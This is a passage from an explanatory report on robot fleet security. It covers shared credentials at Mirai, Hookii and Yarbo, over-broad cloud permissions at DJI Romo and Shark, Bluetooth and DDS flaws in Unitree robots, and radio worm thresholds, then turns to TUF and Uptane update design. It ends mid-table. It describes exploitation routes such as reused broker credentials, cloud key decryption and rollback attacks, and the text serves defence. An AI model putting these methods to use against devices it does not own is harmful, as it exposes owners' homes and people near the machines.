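The best-known case of shared secrets is Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016. Many cameras, video recorders and routers left the factory with the same few logins. Mirai searched the internet for such devices and tried logins from a list of 62, and later versions used other logins too. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but the factory password still worked, so Mirai could infect it again.

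All Hookii mowers shared one credential for the message broker, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took it from a single mower. The broker's management console also still had its default administrator login. The team used the console to count 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. The count covers only mowers online at the time, so Hookii may have sold many more. Giving each mower its own credential would not have been enough, because the administrator login alone gave control of the fleet. The team tried to report the flaws to Hookii, but the paper mentions no reply.

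Yarbo, whose robots mow lawns and clear snow, used shared secrets in at least three places. Every robot had the same root password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that owners could not change it. Information Age explains that they could set a new one, but the next firmware update would restore the original. Yarbo's support staff also used a remote-access service with shared credentials. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a disclosure by a group of hackers in Austin, that service worked through home routers and survived factory resets and ordinary updates.

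The third shared secret was a set of broker credentials in Yarbo's phone apps. The credentials were the same for every customer, according to the flaw's official record in the public catalogue run by MITRE, a US non-profit. Anyone with them could read data from the whole fleet and command any robot by its serial number.

Makris, who found these flaws, could see about 11,000 Yarbo robots, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States, according to TechSpot. He could also restart a robot while its owner was using the emergency stop. That is a good reason to build the emergency stop on a machine with blades so that no software can override it.

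Yarbo at first defended the access as a support feature. But on 8 May 2026, a day after Makris published his report, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted in a statement for Yarbo (2026) that the "core technical findings are accurate" and took personal responsibility for what the company shipped. By then Yarbo had reset the root passwords and temporarily disabled the remote-access tunnels. It promised to give each robot its own credentials.

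In June, CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026) still warned that attackers could obtain the credentials built into Yarbo's robots and potentially send commands to the fleet. Yarbo reported in a progress update (2026) that it had retired the old fleet-wide root credentials but was still developing separate credentials for each robot, which it could renew and revoke. A later update introduced them. According to Yarbo, each robot now uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials, and the broker restricts owners to robots they own or have permission to use.

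If Yarbo has built this as described, it has gone from one of the worst designs to a good one within months. But the protection on the robot itself depends on new firmware, and a mower that has been in a shed since spring still runs the old version. Yarbo had to ask owners who had taken their robots offline to reconnect them for the fix.

In its first plan, Yarbo said that it would derive each robot's password from the robot's identity. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums deterministic root password* (2025) records that Ecovacs robots used a similar method, computing their root password from the model and serial number. Every robot had a different password, but anyone who learned the formula could work out all of them. A maker can prevent outsiders from repeating the calculation by adding a secret to it and keeping that secret on a well-guarded server, but anyone who steals the secret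 can get every password. Random passwords, or keys that each robot generates itself, avoid this problem.

### Missing permission checks in DJI Romo and Shark

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he extracted the token that proved to DJI's servers that he owned his vacuum. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

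Azdoufal used his own token, not a stolen or forged one. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's broker had no rules about which topics a client could read, so anyone who had logged in could subscribe to all of them. The traffic had always been encrypted, as DJI pointed out, but this did not prevent the access because encryption protects messages on their way to and from the broker, and the broker itself was sending Azdoufal other people's messages.

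A reporter for The Verge watched Azdoufal's laptop catalogue 6,700 devices in nine minutes, according to the report reproduced in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, he could reach more than 10,000 devices. Given only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, he could see that it was cleaning the living room, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

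By then DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras and controls, so the reporter could confirm that data and maps had leaked, but not that Azdoufal had earlier been able to drive strangers' vacuums and watch through their cameras. DJI accepts that the flaw could in theory have exposed live video.

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the flaw was fixed. The company later said that its 8 February patch had not reached every server and that a second patch on 10 February completed the fix. An operator that corrects a permission rule should therefore test every server from outside before announcing the fix.

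DJI says it had found the flaw itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that the company still promised him $30,000 for one of his findings. DJI found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data, and it attributes nearly all the activity to researchers, with a handful of possible exceptions.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* also lists three security certifications for Romo, including one to the European standard ETSI EN 303 645. That standard, which bans universal default passwords among other things, mostly covers the device in the customer's home. Romo's flaw was in DJI's cloud, so a buyer needs separate evidence about the security of the servers.

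The Shark vacuums are the clearest example of robots that had individual certificates but overly broad permissions. The researcher, who publishes as tokay0, opened a vacuum he had bought and found its key and certificate stored as ordinary files. The rule attached to that certificate let its holder send messages to any Shark vacuum in the same AWS region. He used these credentials to take control of a second vacuum, which he also owned, and watch through its camera.

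In 24 hours, tokay0 saw the serial numbers of 1,517,605 vacuums whose traffic he could observe. Of those, 673,816, or 44%, sent a type of reply that he takes as a sign that they can run commands from the cloud. The second figure is an estimate of how many vacuums an attacker could have taken over, and neither figure is a count of compromised machines. Rogerson (2026) writes in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* that these machines responded to a "command probe", which sounds as though tokay0 had sent commands to them. The Hacker News reports that he only observed their replies and tested the attack on vacuums he had bought himself.

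The numbers aren't upper limits either. They cover one region on one day, and a vacuum that was switched off would not appear.

The second vacuum, which tokay0 attacked, was a different model with firmware several years newer. Its certificate had a correct rule that kept it from reaching other vacuums. tokay0 infers that SharkNinja, the maker, had at some point fixed how it issued certificates but left the old ones unchanged. The correct rule did not protect the newer vacuum, because the broker applied the rule attached to the sender's certificate. The broker let a message sent with an old certificate go anywhere, and the newer vacuum ran the command in it.

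SharkNinja could fix the flaw without updating any firmware. It only had to replace the over-broad rule in its cloud account, and the new rule would immediately apply to every certificate that used it. But SharkNinja patched the flaw only on 20 July 2026, according to Rogerson. That was 131 days after tokay0 sent the details and a week after he published them. The company says it has completely addressed the flaw, but doesn't say in its statement whether the vacuums still run whatever commands the cloud delivers. If they do, anyone who broke into SharkNinja's servers could still run commands on the vacuums. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State, whom Rogerson interviewed, counts this function as a weakness in its own right, along with the poor protection of the key and the missing permission check.

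### How far one stolen key reaches in a fleet of 10,000

The delivery company can work out its own exposure from these cases. The table covers a scenario in which a thief extracts the key or password from one robot in a 500-robot depot where all the robots use the same broker.

| Design | Robots the thief can reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One secret for the whole fleet | 10,000 | Replace the secret on every robot |
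| One secret per depot | 500 | Replace the secret on 500 robots |
| Passwords computed from serial numbers | 10,000, once the thief knows the formula and can reach a login | Replace every password |
| Individual keys, over-broad rule | 10,000 | Correct the rule on the server and revoke one key |
| Individual keys in files, correct rule | 1 | Revoke one key |
| Individual keys in protected chips, correct rule | 1, while the thief controls the robot or its chip | Revoke one key |

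Three of these designs let the thief reach all 10,000 robots, but some are much harder to repair than others. Suppose the company replaces a fleet-wide secret, and after a week 9,500 robots have the new one. If the broker keeps accepting the old secret, the thief keeps access. If it stops, the other 500 robots lose their connection and can't download the new secret, so someone has to visit them. With individual keys and an over-broad rule, the company can correct the rule in an afternoon without disconnecting any robots.

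Splitting the fleet between separate regional brokers limits the damage somewhat. If two brokers each served 5,000 robots, a stolen key with overly broad permissions would expose the 5,000 robots on its broker. The Shark certificates were limited to one region, but tokay0 still saw about 1.5 million vacuums.

Correcting most of the certificates hardly helps. Suppose the company has given 9,900 robots certificates with a correct rule, while 100 old robots keep the over-broad one. A single old certificate still gives access to all 10,000 robots, and a thief can look for one deliberately, because old models look different and are sold second-hand. Even a thief who opened robots at random would have an even chance of finding an old certificate after 69 robots (0.99^69 is about 0.5). The company would be far safer changing the rule on the server for all certificates, old and new, than waiting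 for the old robots to be retired.

### Tests a buyer can run

A buyer with two robots and some technical help can check most of this. The buyer should first get the maker's written permission, since the tests use the maker's servers, and should target only their own robots. The maker's own engineers should test wildcard subscriptions, because these could expose strangers' homes, as happened with Romo.

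The most useful test is to connect with robot A's credential, then try to read robot B's status and make B do something harmless, such as flash a light. The server should refuse both requests. If the maker keeps the key in a protected chip, the tester has to run the test from robot A itself.

For the Shark vacuums, the result would have depended on which robot was A, the sender. Someone with an old certificate could command a newer vacuum, but the newer vacuum's certificate did not give control of any other device. The delivery company's robots were made in 12 different years, so it should repeat the test with a sender from each year, and run more tests if the maker changed its certificates partway through a year.

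Romo's half-finished patch is a reason to repeat the test many times. If 10% of the servers still have the old rule and each connection goes to a random server, a single attempt will miss the problem 90% of the time. After 29 attempts, the chance that all of them have missed it falls below 5%. The maker can check more reliably by testing each server directly.

To check for shared secrets, the buyer can compare the credentials stored on two robots or ask the maker to show that their public keys differ. The buyer can also change any password the owner is able to change, install the next update and check whether the old password works again, as it would have on a Yarbo mower.

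To test revocation, the buyer asks the maker to revoke robot A's credential while A is connected and parked. A's connection should close within minutes, and robot B should keep working. If the maker can't revoke one robot's credential without disturbing the others, the robots probably share a secret. To test resale, the buyer moves robot A to a second account and tries to command it from the first, which should fail.

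Each test covers only the route it uses. A maker may have strict access checks on its message broker but weak ones on its video server, so the buyer should ask for a list of every service that can reach the robot and repeat the robot A and robot B test on each. Cloud tests also miss connections that bypass the cloud. The Yarbo mower contained a second message broker, which, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), accepted commands from any device on the same network without a login.

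## Protecting the radio and network links around the robot

The Yarbo mower's local broker is one link that bypasses the cloud. A delivery robot may have three others: Bluetooth for set-up, its own Wi-Fi network, and the message bus that connects its programs. The company's cloud broker can't check permissions on any of these links because their messages never pass through it.

These links can only be used from near the robot, but an attacker can do that remotely through a compromised device already nearby. Kimwolf, for example, reached devices inside homes through phones and TV boxes that were already there. Robots also spend much of their time near other robots, so a compromised one may be able to attack its neighbours by radio.

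### Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the message bus

A new robot doesn't have the password for the Wi-Fi network it is supposed to join, and many robots have no screen to type it on. The owner's phone therefore sends the password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link. In BLE, two devices can agree on encryption keys through a procedure called pairing, but the maker decides whether the robot requires it. The simplest kind of pairing encrypts the link without verifying the identity of the other device. A stronger kind also needs a secret shared outside the BLE link, such as a code that the owner scans from inside the robot's cover. Scanning takes a few seconds at set-up and adds no delay afterwards. The main upkeep is recording 10,000 codes and helping owners who lose theirs.

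Some robots also create their own Wi-Fi network so that a technician can control them where there is no other connection. Often the Wi-Fi password is the only check, so anyone who has it can reach the robot's control page and video stream. The maker can give each robot a different Wi-Fi password and require a login and encryption for every service on the network. Opening an encrypted connection usually takes only a fraction of a second, but it is harder to give technicians personal logins that still work in a basement with no internet.

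The message bus in ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, normally uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. Like MQTT, DDS sorts messages into topics, but it has no broker. Programs announce themselves on the network, find others that handle the topics they want, and exchange messages directly. By default they don't authenticate each other, so any program that can reach the bus can read camera images or publish commands. That is tolerable on a cable sealed inside one robot, but if the bus extends over Wi-Fi, every laptop and phone on that network can join it.

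### What SROS2 protects and what it costs

An extension called DDS Security can keep unauthorized programs off the bus. Each program gets a key, a certificate and a signed file that lists the topics it may read or publish. Programs check each other's certificates when they connect, and can encrypt the data they exchange. The SROS2 tools generate these keys and files. *SROS2* (2022), the paper that presents the tools, describes earlier ways of securing ROS as so demanding that they were hard to use.

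Managing certificates is still such a burden that teams frequently leave security off, according to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). Other teams configure only part of it and wrongly believe that their robots are protected. If a company has 10,000 delivery robots that each run 30 programs, and each program has its own certificate, the fleet has 300,000 certificates. If each certificate lasts one year, the company has to renew about 822 a day. It could cut the total to 10,000 by letting all the programs on a robot share one identity, but an intruder in any program would then have the permissions of all 30.

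Encryption also slows messages down. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) measured delay and throughput on wired and wireless networks, and found that DDS Security performed worse than a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that carries all the traffic between two machines. It also found that the default DDS software did not follow the security standard. These results are eight years old, so a maker should measure its own robots. An extra millisecond hardly matters to a program that sends a new destination once a minute, but a program that corrects the motors 1,000 times a second has only one millisecond for each correction.

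In 2022, Deng and colleagues found flaws in the design of SROS2. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, the flaws let a participant keep access it should have lost, even with security switched on. A robot that the delivery company had sold or reported stolen might still be able to join the bus at its old depot. Later releases may have fixed some of these flaws, but a release number doesn't prove that a particular robot has the fixes. The company can test a robot by withdrawing one program's permissions and checking that other programs refuse its messages, straight away and after a restart.

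SROS2 also does little against an intruder who already has root access. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) point out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* that DDS Security assumes the operating system beneath it is secure and doesn't keep checking that it is. They bypassed DDS Security by spying on the encryption library and altering a configuration file. So SROS2 is worth using mostly where the message bus extends beyond the robot.

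### Unitree's robots, from UniPwn to UniBLEed

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw affecting two robot dog models and two humanoid models from Unitree. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but every unit used the same key, and anyone who had it could pass as an authorised user, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots also failed to check the Wi-Fi details they received, so an attacker could hide commands in them that ran with root access. The same flaw could affect four models because Unitree derives all its firmware from the same code, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-35027*).

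Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable because an infected robot could attack others in Bluetooth range. The demonstration they published only restarted a robot. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and by July the company had stopped replying. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Attackers could exploit the local network as well as the Bluetooth flaw. In a 2025 paper on Unitree's G1 humanoid, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the messages on its DDS bus were unencrypted, so anyone on the local network could collect sound, video and laser scans just by listening. They still considered the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

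Attackers on the same network as Unitree's Go2 robot dog could plant programs on it, a more serious problem than eavesdropping. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and another researcher found the DDS flaw two days after their robot arrived. One topic accepted programs from anyone on the network, without authentication or access control, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) confirms. A planted program ran with root access when the owner pressed a button on the controller, and it remained on the robot after a restart.

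Newer firmware for the ordinary Go2 had hidden that topic, which blocked the original attack. The day they learned this, the researchers reached the same vulnerable code through Unitree's phone app. Unitree patched the app route in February 2026, but Laflamme expects the DDS flaw to remain in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and teaching. He cites "the nature and requirements of that offering", which presumably means those customers want to program the robot over an open bus. An operator who builds a fleet from EDU robots should therefore plan to protect the bus itself.

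Laflamme's next disclosure, UniBLEed, came on 27 August 2026 and concerned the G1 EDU. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he found two routes to root access and reproduced the flaws on four robots. Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) notes that one route started from the robot's network socket or its own Wi-Fi. A service there passed messages to the DDS bus without requiring a login.

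The Bluetooth attack worked even though Unitree had replaced a single shared key with a separate key for each robot. A G1 would send an encrypted copy of its key to any nearby device without pairing, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. This design would have been reasonable if the cloud had checked who was asking, but *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the cloud decrypted the key for anyone with a free account, whether or not they owned the robot. With the key, a stranger could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, and a memory error in the code that handled those settings then gave them root access to the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker.

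Laflamme also made one G1 infect another, demonstrating a worm that had previously only been predicted. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested it on only two robots, in one room. Nobody has publicly shown how it would behave among 50 robots that move around, lose their connections and run different firmware.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July, before Laflamme published. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a copy of that robot's key from before the fix. The fix didn't invalidate keys the server had already given out, so Unitree would also have to replace those.

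Fixing the flaws on the robot itself required new firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it. Owners should install it and keep Bluetooth off where possible. Unitree has handled vulnerability reports better since UniPwn. It opened a disclosure programme in November 2025, and Laflamme praises its security team for answering quickly.

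### The Vision 60 and its operator

Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) warned that the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record traffic, imitate the tablet and take full control. The link works over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi, so the attacker might not need to be nearby. An attacker could also plug a Wi-Fi access point into one of the robot's sockets and join its internal network, where ROS 2 ran without authentication.

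In July, a second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), covered version 5.5.0 of the control app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch the cameras, drive the robot and trigger the emergency stop. Another flaw allowed an attacker on the local network to disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator would also lose any stop button that depends on the same link, so the robot needs a way to stop that works without that link.

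INCIBE listed no solution in either advisory. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws without telling the institute, but a buyer should ask for evidence of the fixes before putting the robot near people.

### How an infection spreads between neighbours

In the best study of infection by radio, *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues (2017) built a worm for Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate by a short-range radio standard called Zigbee. Two design failures made it possible. A lamp was supposed to accept a new controller only within about a metre, but a bug in the distance check let an ordinary transmitter take over lamps from as far as 400 metres outdoors. Every lamp of the same model also used the same secret key to check new firmware.

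Philips Hue lamps verified firmware updates with a shared symmetric key. The same key could also produce an update, so every lamp contained what an attacker needed to make firmware for all of them. Researchers recovered the key within days by measuring a lamp's power consumption with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. An infected lamp could then install malicious firmware on its neighbours without using the internet, and separating the owners' networks would not have stopped it. Walsh (2016) reports in *Drone Hack Targets Philips Hue Lights, ZigBee* that Philips issued a patch.

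The researchers took over real lamps from a car and a drone, but they only calculated how a city-wide outbreak would go. They used percolation theory, the same mathematics as in the Manhattan traffic study. Scatter N lamps at random over an area A, and suppose each can infect any other within a distance r. The circle around a lamp covers πr², so the average lamp has

m = Nπr²/A

neighbours in range. If m is small, an infection dies out in a local cluster. Simulations show that one cluster suddenly connects much of the area when m reaches about 4.51. One neighbour each isn't enough, because neighbours tend to be close to one another as well, and many attempts at infection hit lamps that already have it. Setting m to 4.51 and solving for N gives the critical number of lamps:

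N = 4.51A/(πr²)

Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. With a range of 100 metres, the critical number of lamps, N, is 4.51 × 105,000,000/(π × 10,000), or about 15,000. Ronen and colleagues thought Paris had almost certainly passed that number already, though they inferred this from the lamps' popularity and had no count. N also depends heavily on the range, because r is squared. Philips engineers told them the range in a dense city can be less than 30 metres. At 30 metres, N rises to nearly 170,000, which makes the claim about Paris much less certain.

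In a one-hectare warehouse (10,000 square metres), if an infected robot can reach others within 10 metres, the critical number is 4.51 × 10,000/(π × 100), or about 144 robots. At a range of 30 metres, it is about 16. Both figures are rough, particularly the second, because a robot near a wall has fewer neighbours and 16 robots are too few for a sharp threshold. Shelves and metal racks also shorten the range.

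The delivery company's depots are well above both thresholds. If 500 robots park in one hectare, each has almost 16 neighbours within 10 metres, and the infection could cross the depot even with a range of only 5.4 metres. To bring the number of vulnerable robots down to the threshold, the company would have to patch 71% of its robots if the range is 10 metres and 97% if it is 30 metres.

Because robots move, they can spread an infection at much lower densities than lamps can. Suppose only ten robots work in the warehouse, one per 1,000 square metres, and the radio range is 10 metres. Each robot has about 0.3 neighbours at any moment, so an infection would usually not spread if the robots were parked. But an infected robot driving at one metre a second sweeps a strip 20 metres wide, or 20 square metres every second, so it comes within range of another robot about every 50 seconds. Ronen and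 colleagues mention an earlier worm that spread between phones as their owners passed each other.

Whether one robot can infect another as they pass depends on how long the attack takes. In this example the two robots stay in range for about 16 seconds on average, so an attack that needs a minute would normally fail. It would succeed at the charging station, where robots stand side by side for hours. A robot that moves to another depot can carry the infection there, so the company should check the robot's firmware before parking it among the others.

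### Which defences to put in place first

Switching off set-up mode after use should come first, because it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. A key protects only the code that runs after the robot has checked the key, and UniBLEed began with messages that the G1 accepted before any such check. If the Bluetooth set-up service isn't running, a stranger can't exploit its flaws. If a robot needs only ten minutes of set-up a year, the maker can keep the service off the rest of the time with almost no inconvenience to the owner. A buyer can check whether the service is off by trying to open the robot's settings from a second phone an hour after set-up.

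The depot's Wi-Fi password will eventually change, so the robot needs a way to reopen set-up mode. That should require someone to be physically present, for instance to press a button behind a locked cover that opens the service for five minutes. An infected delivery robot can't press a button on its neighbour, which stops a worm that depends on this service. Signal strength is a poor substitute for a button, as the lamps showed, because software has to judge distance from it and may get it wrong.

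The next step is to give each robot its own keys for the links that must stay open while it works. These keys help only if the servers check ownership before issuing them and every service requires one. Message bus traffic that leaves the robot needs SROS2 or a VPN. For traffic inside the robot, the maker can often avoid having to maintain keys by keeping the bus off the Wi-Fi connection and the external sockets.

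| Defence | UniPwn | UniBLEed over Bluetooth | Go2 bus flaw | Vision 60 Wi-Fi flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up mode off after use | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Button needed to reopen set-up | Blocks strangers who can't touch the robot | Same | No effect | No effect |
| Per-robot keys and ownership checks | Keep out anyone without that robot's key | Same | Block strangers if the bus requires keys | Block strangers if every service requires keys |
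| Separate motor network | Limits the harm if Bluetooth runs on another computer | Same | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

Separating the motor network comes last only because it usually requires a hardware change, which the maker has to plan before production. In this design, the radios connect to one computer and the motor controllers to another. A small gateway between them passes on speed and direction commands within fixed limits and blocks firmware. On the G1 EDU, root access to a single computer also gave control of the motors. Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds. With a gateway, the same intruder could still send the robot the wrong way, but no faster than the gateway allows.

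Operators who have already bought their robots have fewer choices. For Unitree robots, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches recommended using an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling Bluetooth, according to IEEE Spectrum. Both are necessary, because an isolated network doesn't stop a nearby robot from attacking over Bluetooth. He added that owners have to hack the robot "to secure it for real". A buyer should check before signing whether the maker lets operators switch Bluetooth off, since an operator can't practically hack 10,000 robots one by one and then keep them all on the maker's updates.

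## Designing an update channel that survives a break-in

Anyone who takes over the update channel can replace the software on all 10,000 delivery robots, just as their maker can. In a common design, the maker signs every update with one key, and each robot downloads it over an encrypted connection to the maker's server. These protections keep an attacker on the network from altering an update, but they help much less once someone has broken into the maker's systems.

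The encrypted connection proves only that the robot has reached the right server. That server needs its secret key at hand to answer each robot, so an intruder on the server can answer in the maker's name. The key that signs updates can be kept somewhere safer, but if robots accept an update with one signature, an intruder has to obtain only one. In 2008 someone got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, signed with the key of the Linux distributor Red Hat. Red Hat believed that the key had never left its protective hardware. Even so, *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reports that there was no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting the key or the malicious files.

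### Attacks that use genuine software

An attacker who controls what a robot downloads can do harm without stealing a key, because old files keep their valid signatures. In a rollback attack, the attacker makes a device install an old, genuine version with known flaws. For example, if version 57 of the delivery robot's software fixed a flaw in its Wi-Fi service, the attacker sends version 52. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps a device from learning that a newer version exists, for instance by resending yesterday's reply that no update was available.

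A mix-and-match attack combines genuine software versions that don't work together. Suppose version 58 sends wheel speeds in millimetres per second, while the old motor firmware expects centimetres. If a robot ran both, its motors would try to turn ten times too fast. An attacker can also send a robot software for another model. If the maker signs everything with one key, a heavy outdoor robot will accept the signature on software for a small indoor one.

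To prevent these attacks, the maker has to sign both the software and some facts about it, called metadata. The metadata includes the software's version number, the hardware it fits, the other versions it works with and an expiry date after which robots stop treating the metadata as current.

Samuel and colleagues compared 16 update systems and variants, and none used signed files to show that its information was recent. Four had no protection against outdated information, and most of the others relied on the encrypted connection. The comparison is 16 years old and covered software for ordinary computers, but a robot maker can easily leave the same gap today because updates still install when they have no expiry date.

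### Four roles in The Update Framework

Expiry dates require the maker to keep signing new files, and to do so every day if robots are to notice within a day that they have stopped hearing about updates. In practice a server will do the signing, so the key has to be kept there, where an intruder is most likely to find it. If the same key also signs software, adding expiry dates makes the fleet less safe.

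Samuel and colleagues solved this with The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of an updater for the anonymity network Tor. TUF divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys can be | What a thief with only these keys can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys for all four roles | Offline | Replace the other keys, then install anything |
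| Targets | Names, sizes and hashes of the software files | Offline | Nothing yet, because no current snapshot lists the forged file |
| Snapshot | A list of the metadata versions that belong together | Offline or on a server | Nothing yet, because no current timestamp names the forged snapshot |
| Timestamp | The name of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | On a server | Hide new updates for a limited time |

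The last column applies when the thief has enough keys for the role and can also answer the robots' requests, for example from a hijacked server. The root file can set a threshold signature rule, under which a file counts as genuine only if at least k of n separate keys have signed it. If the root role requires two of three keys, a thief with only one of them cannot forge a root file.

To check for updates, a robot first downloads the timestamp file. If that file lists a new snapshot, the robot downloads the snapshot, then any other metadata that has changed, and finally the software. At each step after the first, it already has the expected hash of the file it is downloading. It rejects metadata that has expired or is older than the version it already has.

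An attacker without the root keys needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys together to install malicious software. Many makers will want to automate the timestamp and snapshot roles, and if both keys are on the update server, one break-in exposes both. The fleet's safety then depends on the targets key, so that key has to stay offline.

The expiry dates determine how long a freeze can last. Suppose the timestamp file is valid for one day, the snapshot for seven, the targets file for 90 and the root file for a year. An attacker with no keys can freeze a robot for at most a day, until its timestamp expires. An attacker with the timestamp key can keep signing new timestamps for an old snapshot, but that snapshot expires within seven days. An attacker who also has the snapshot key can continue the freeze until the targets file expires, which can take up to 90 days.

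Expiry dates on update metadata only work if the robot has a trustworthy source of time, since a robot with a slow clock might accept metadata that expired months ago.

Sending the extra files takes little bandwidth. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF with Python's public software library, which then had more than 8,000 entries, the snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. A robot maker with a few dozen software files would need only a few kilobytes.

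### How Uptane checks software for each robot

In its basic form, TUF offers every device the same list of software. The delivery robots come from 12 production years and contain different motor controllers, so someone has to decide which files each robot gets. Uptane, a standard for updating cars that builds on TUF, adds a second repository for this purpose. The standard suggests that it could also suit drones and other connected devices.

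The image repository stores the software and the metadata that describes it. The people who run it change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The director is an automated server that looks up each robot in an inventory database and signs a list of what that robot should install. For one update to 10,000 robots, it signs at least 30,000 files, because each robot gets its own targets, snapshot and timestamp files. People with offline keys could hardly keep up with that, so the director's keys have to be online.

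In a car, one controller, called the primary, downloads updates for the others, called secondaries. In a delivery robot, the main computer would be the primary and the motor controllers the secondaries. The primary has to make the full check, which has ten steps:

1. Obtain the time from a secure source.
2. Check the director's root file and learn of any changed keys.
3. Check the director's timestamp file.
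4. Check the director's snapshot file, or stop if nothing has changed since last time.
5. Check the director's targets file, which names the software for each controller.
6. Stop if everything on the list is already installed. Otherwise, check the image repository's root file.
7. Check the image repository's timestamp file.
8. Check the image repository's snapshot file, or go straight to step 10 if it hasn't changed.
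9. Check the image repository's targets file.
10. Compare what the two repositories have signed about each piece of software. The name, length and hashes must match.

In step 10, the primary can also compare a hardware identifier, which names the type of controller the software fits, and a release counter, which goes up with every release. It rejects software whose counter is lower than its current version's. This stops rollback even if an attacker controls the director, because the image repository has to sign the same counter. The standard recommends both fields but doesn't require them, so a buyer should ask whether the maker uses them.

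Release counters also restrict the maker. If version 58 turns out to be faulty, the maker can't send version 57 again and has to release the old code under a new, higher number.

A secondary that is too weak for the full check may do a partial one, which uses only the time and the director's targets file, without comparing that file with the image repository. A controller that can't do even this must not receive updates over the air. The motor controllers are probably the weakest processors on a delivery robot, so they would get the weaker check even though they can hurt someone.

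Uptane also lets the maker delegate signing on the image repository. The maker could authorise its motor supplier to sign files for one type of motor controller and nothing else. Someone who stole the supplier's key couldn't use it to replace the software on the main computer. For more safety, the maker can require both its own signature and the supplier's on the same file.

### One update, then the same update with a thief

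Suppose version 58, which corrects how the robots judge kerbs, needs new motor firmware, version 22. Of the 10,000 robots, 6,000 have type A motor controllers and 4,000 have type B, so the release has three files: the main software and a version of the firmware for each type. Two release engineers sign the image repository's targets file with their offline keys.

Robot 4,217 sends the director a signed report that it has version 57 and type B firmware 21. The director signs a list naming version 58 and type B firmware 22. The main computer makes the full check, finds the same files in the image repository, downloads them, and passes the firmware and the director's list to the motor controllers. The controllers make their partial check, install the firmware while the robot is parked, and report their new versions.

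Suppose an attacker takes over the director, including its online keys, and orders all 10,000 robots to install malicious software. Each robot's main computer refuses because the software has no matching entry in the image repository. The release counter also makes it refuse version 52, and the hardware identifier makes it refuse firmware for the wrong type of motor.

The thief can still withhold the update. If the director's metadata lists nothing new, the robots stop before they check the image repository. The thief can keep signing fresh timestamps, so this could go on until the director's root file expires, up to a year with the dates above. The robots also send their version reports to the director, so the company needs some other way to see what they are running. The thief can also order version 58 without the new motor firmware. Both pieces of software are genuine, and the director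 is the server supposed to check that they work together.

The motor controllers are in more danger if the thief also has access to a robot's internal network. The thief can then bypass the main computer's full check by sending the controllers a forged list signed with the director's key. The controllers accept it because they make only the partial check. The thief can't put malicious firmware on any robot with the director's key alone, but with a wormable flaw that opens the internal networks in one depot, the thief could reach the motors of 500 robots.

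Uptane's threat model excludes an attacker who takes over both repositories, but the damage in that case still depends on which keys the attacker gets. If the image repository's targets and root keys were offline, the attacker can't get a new file past the full check. If the targets keys were on the server, malicious software passes every check and all 10,000 robots accept it, possibly within a day if they look for updates daily. The company could use its offline root keys to replace the stolen ones, but a robot already running the attacker's software might ignore the change.

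| What the thief controls | Main computers that accept malicious software | Motor controllers with a partial check |
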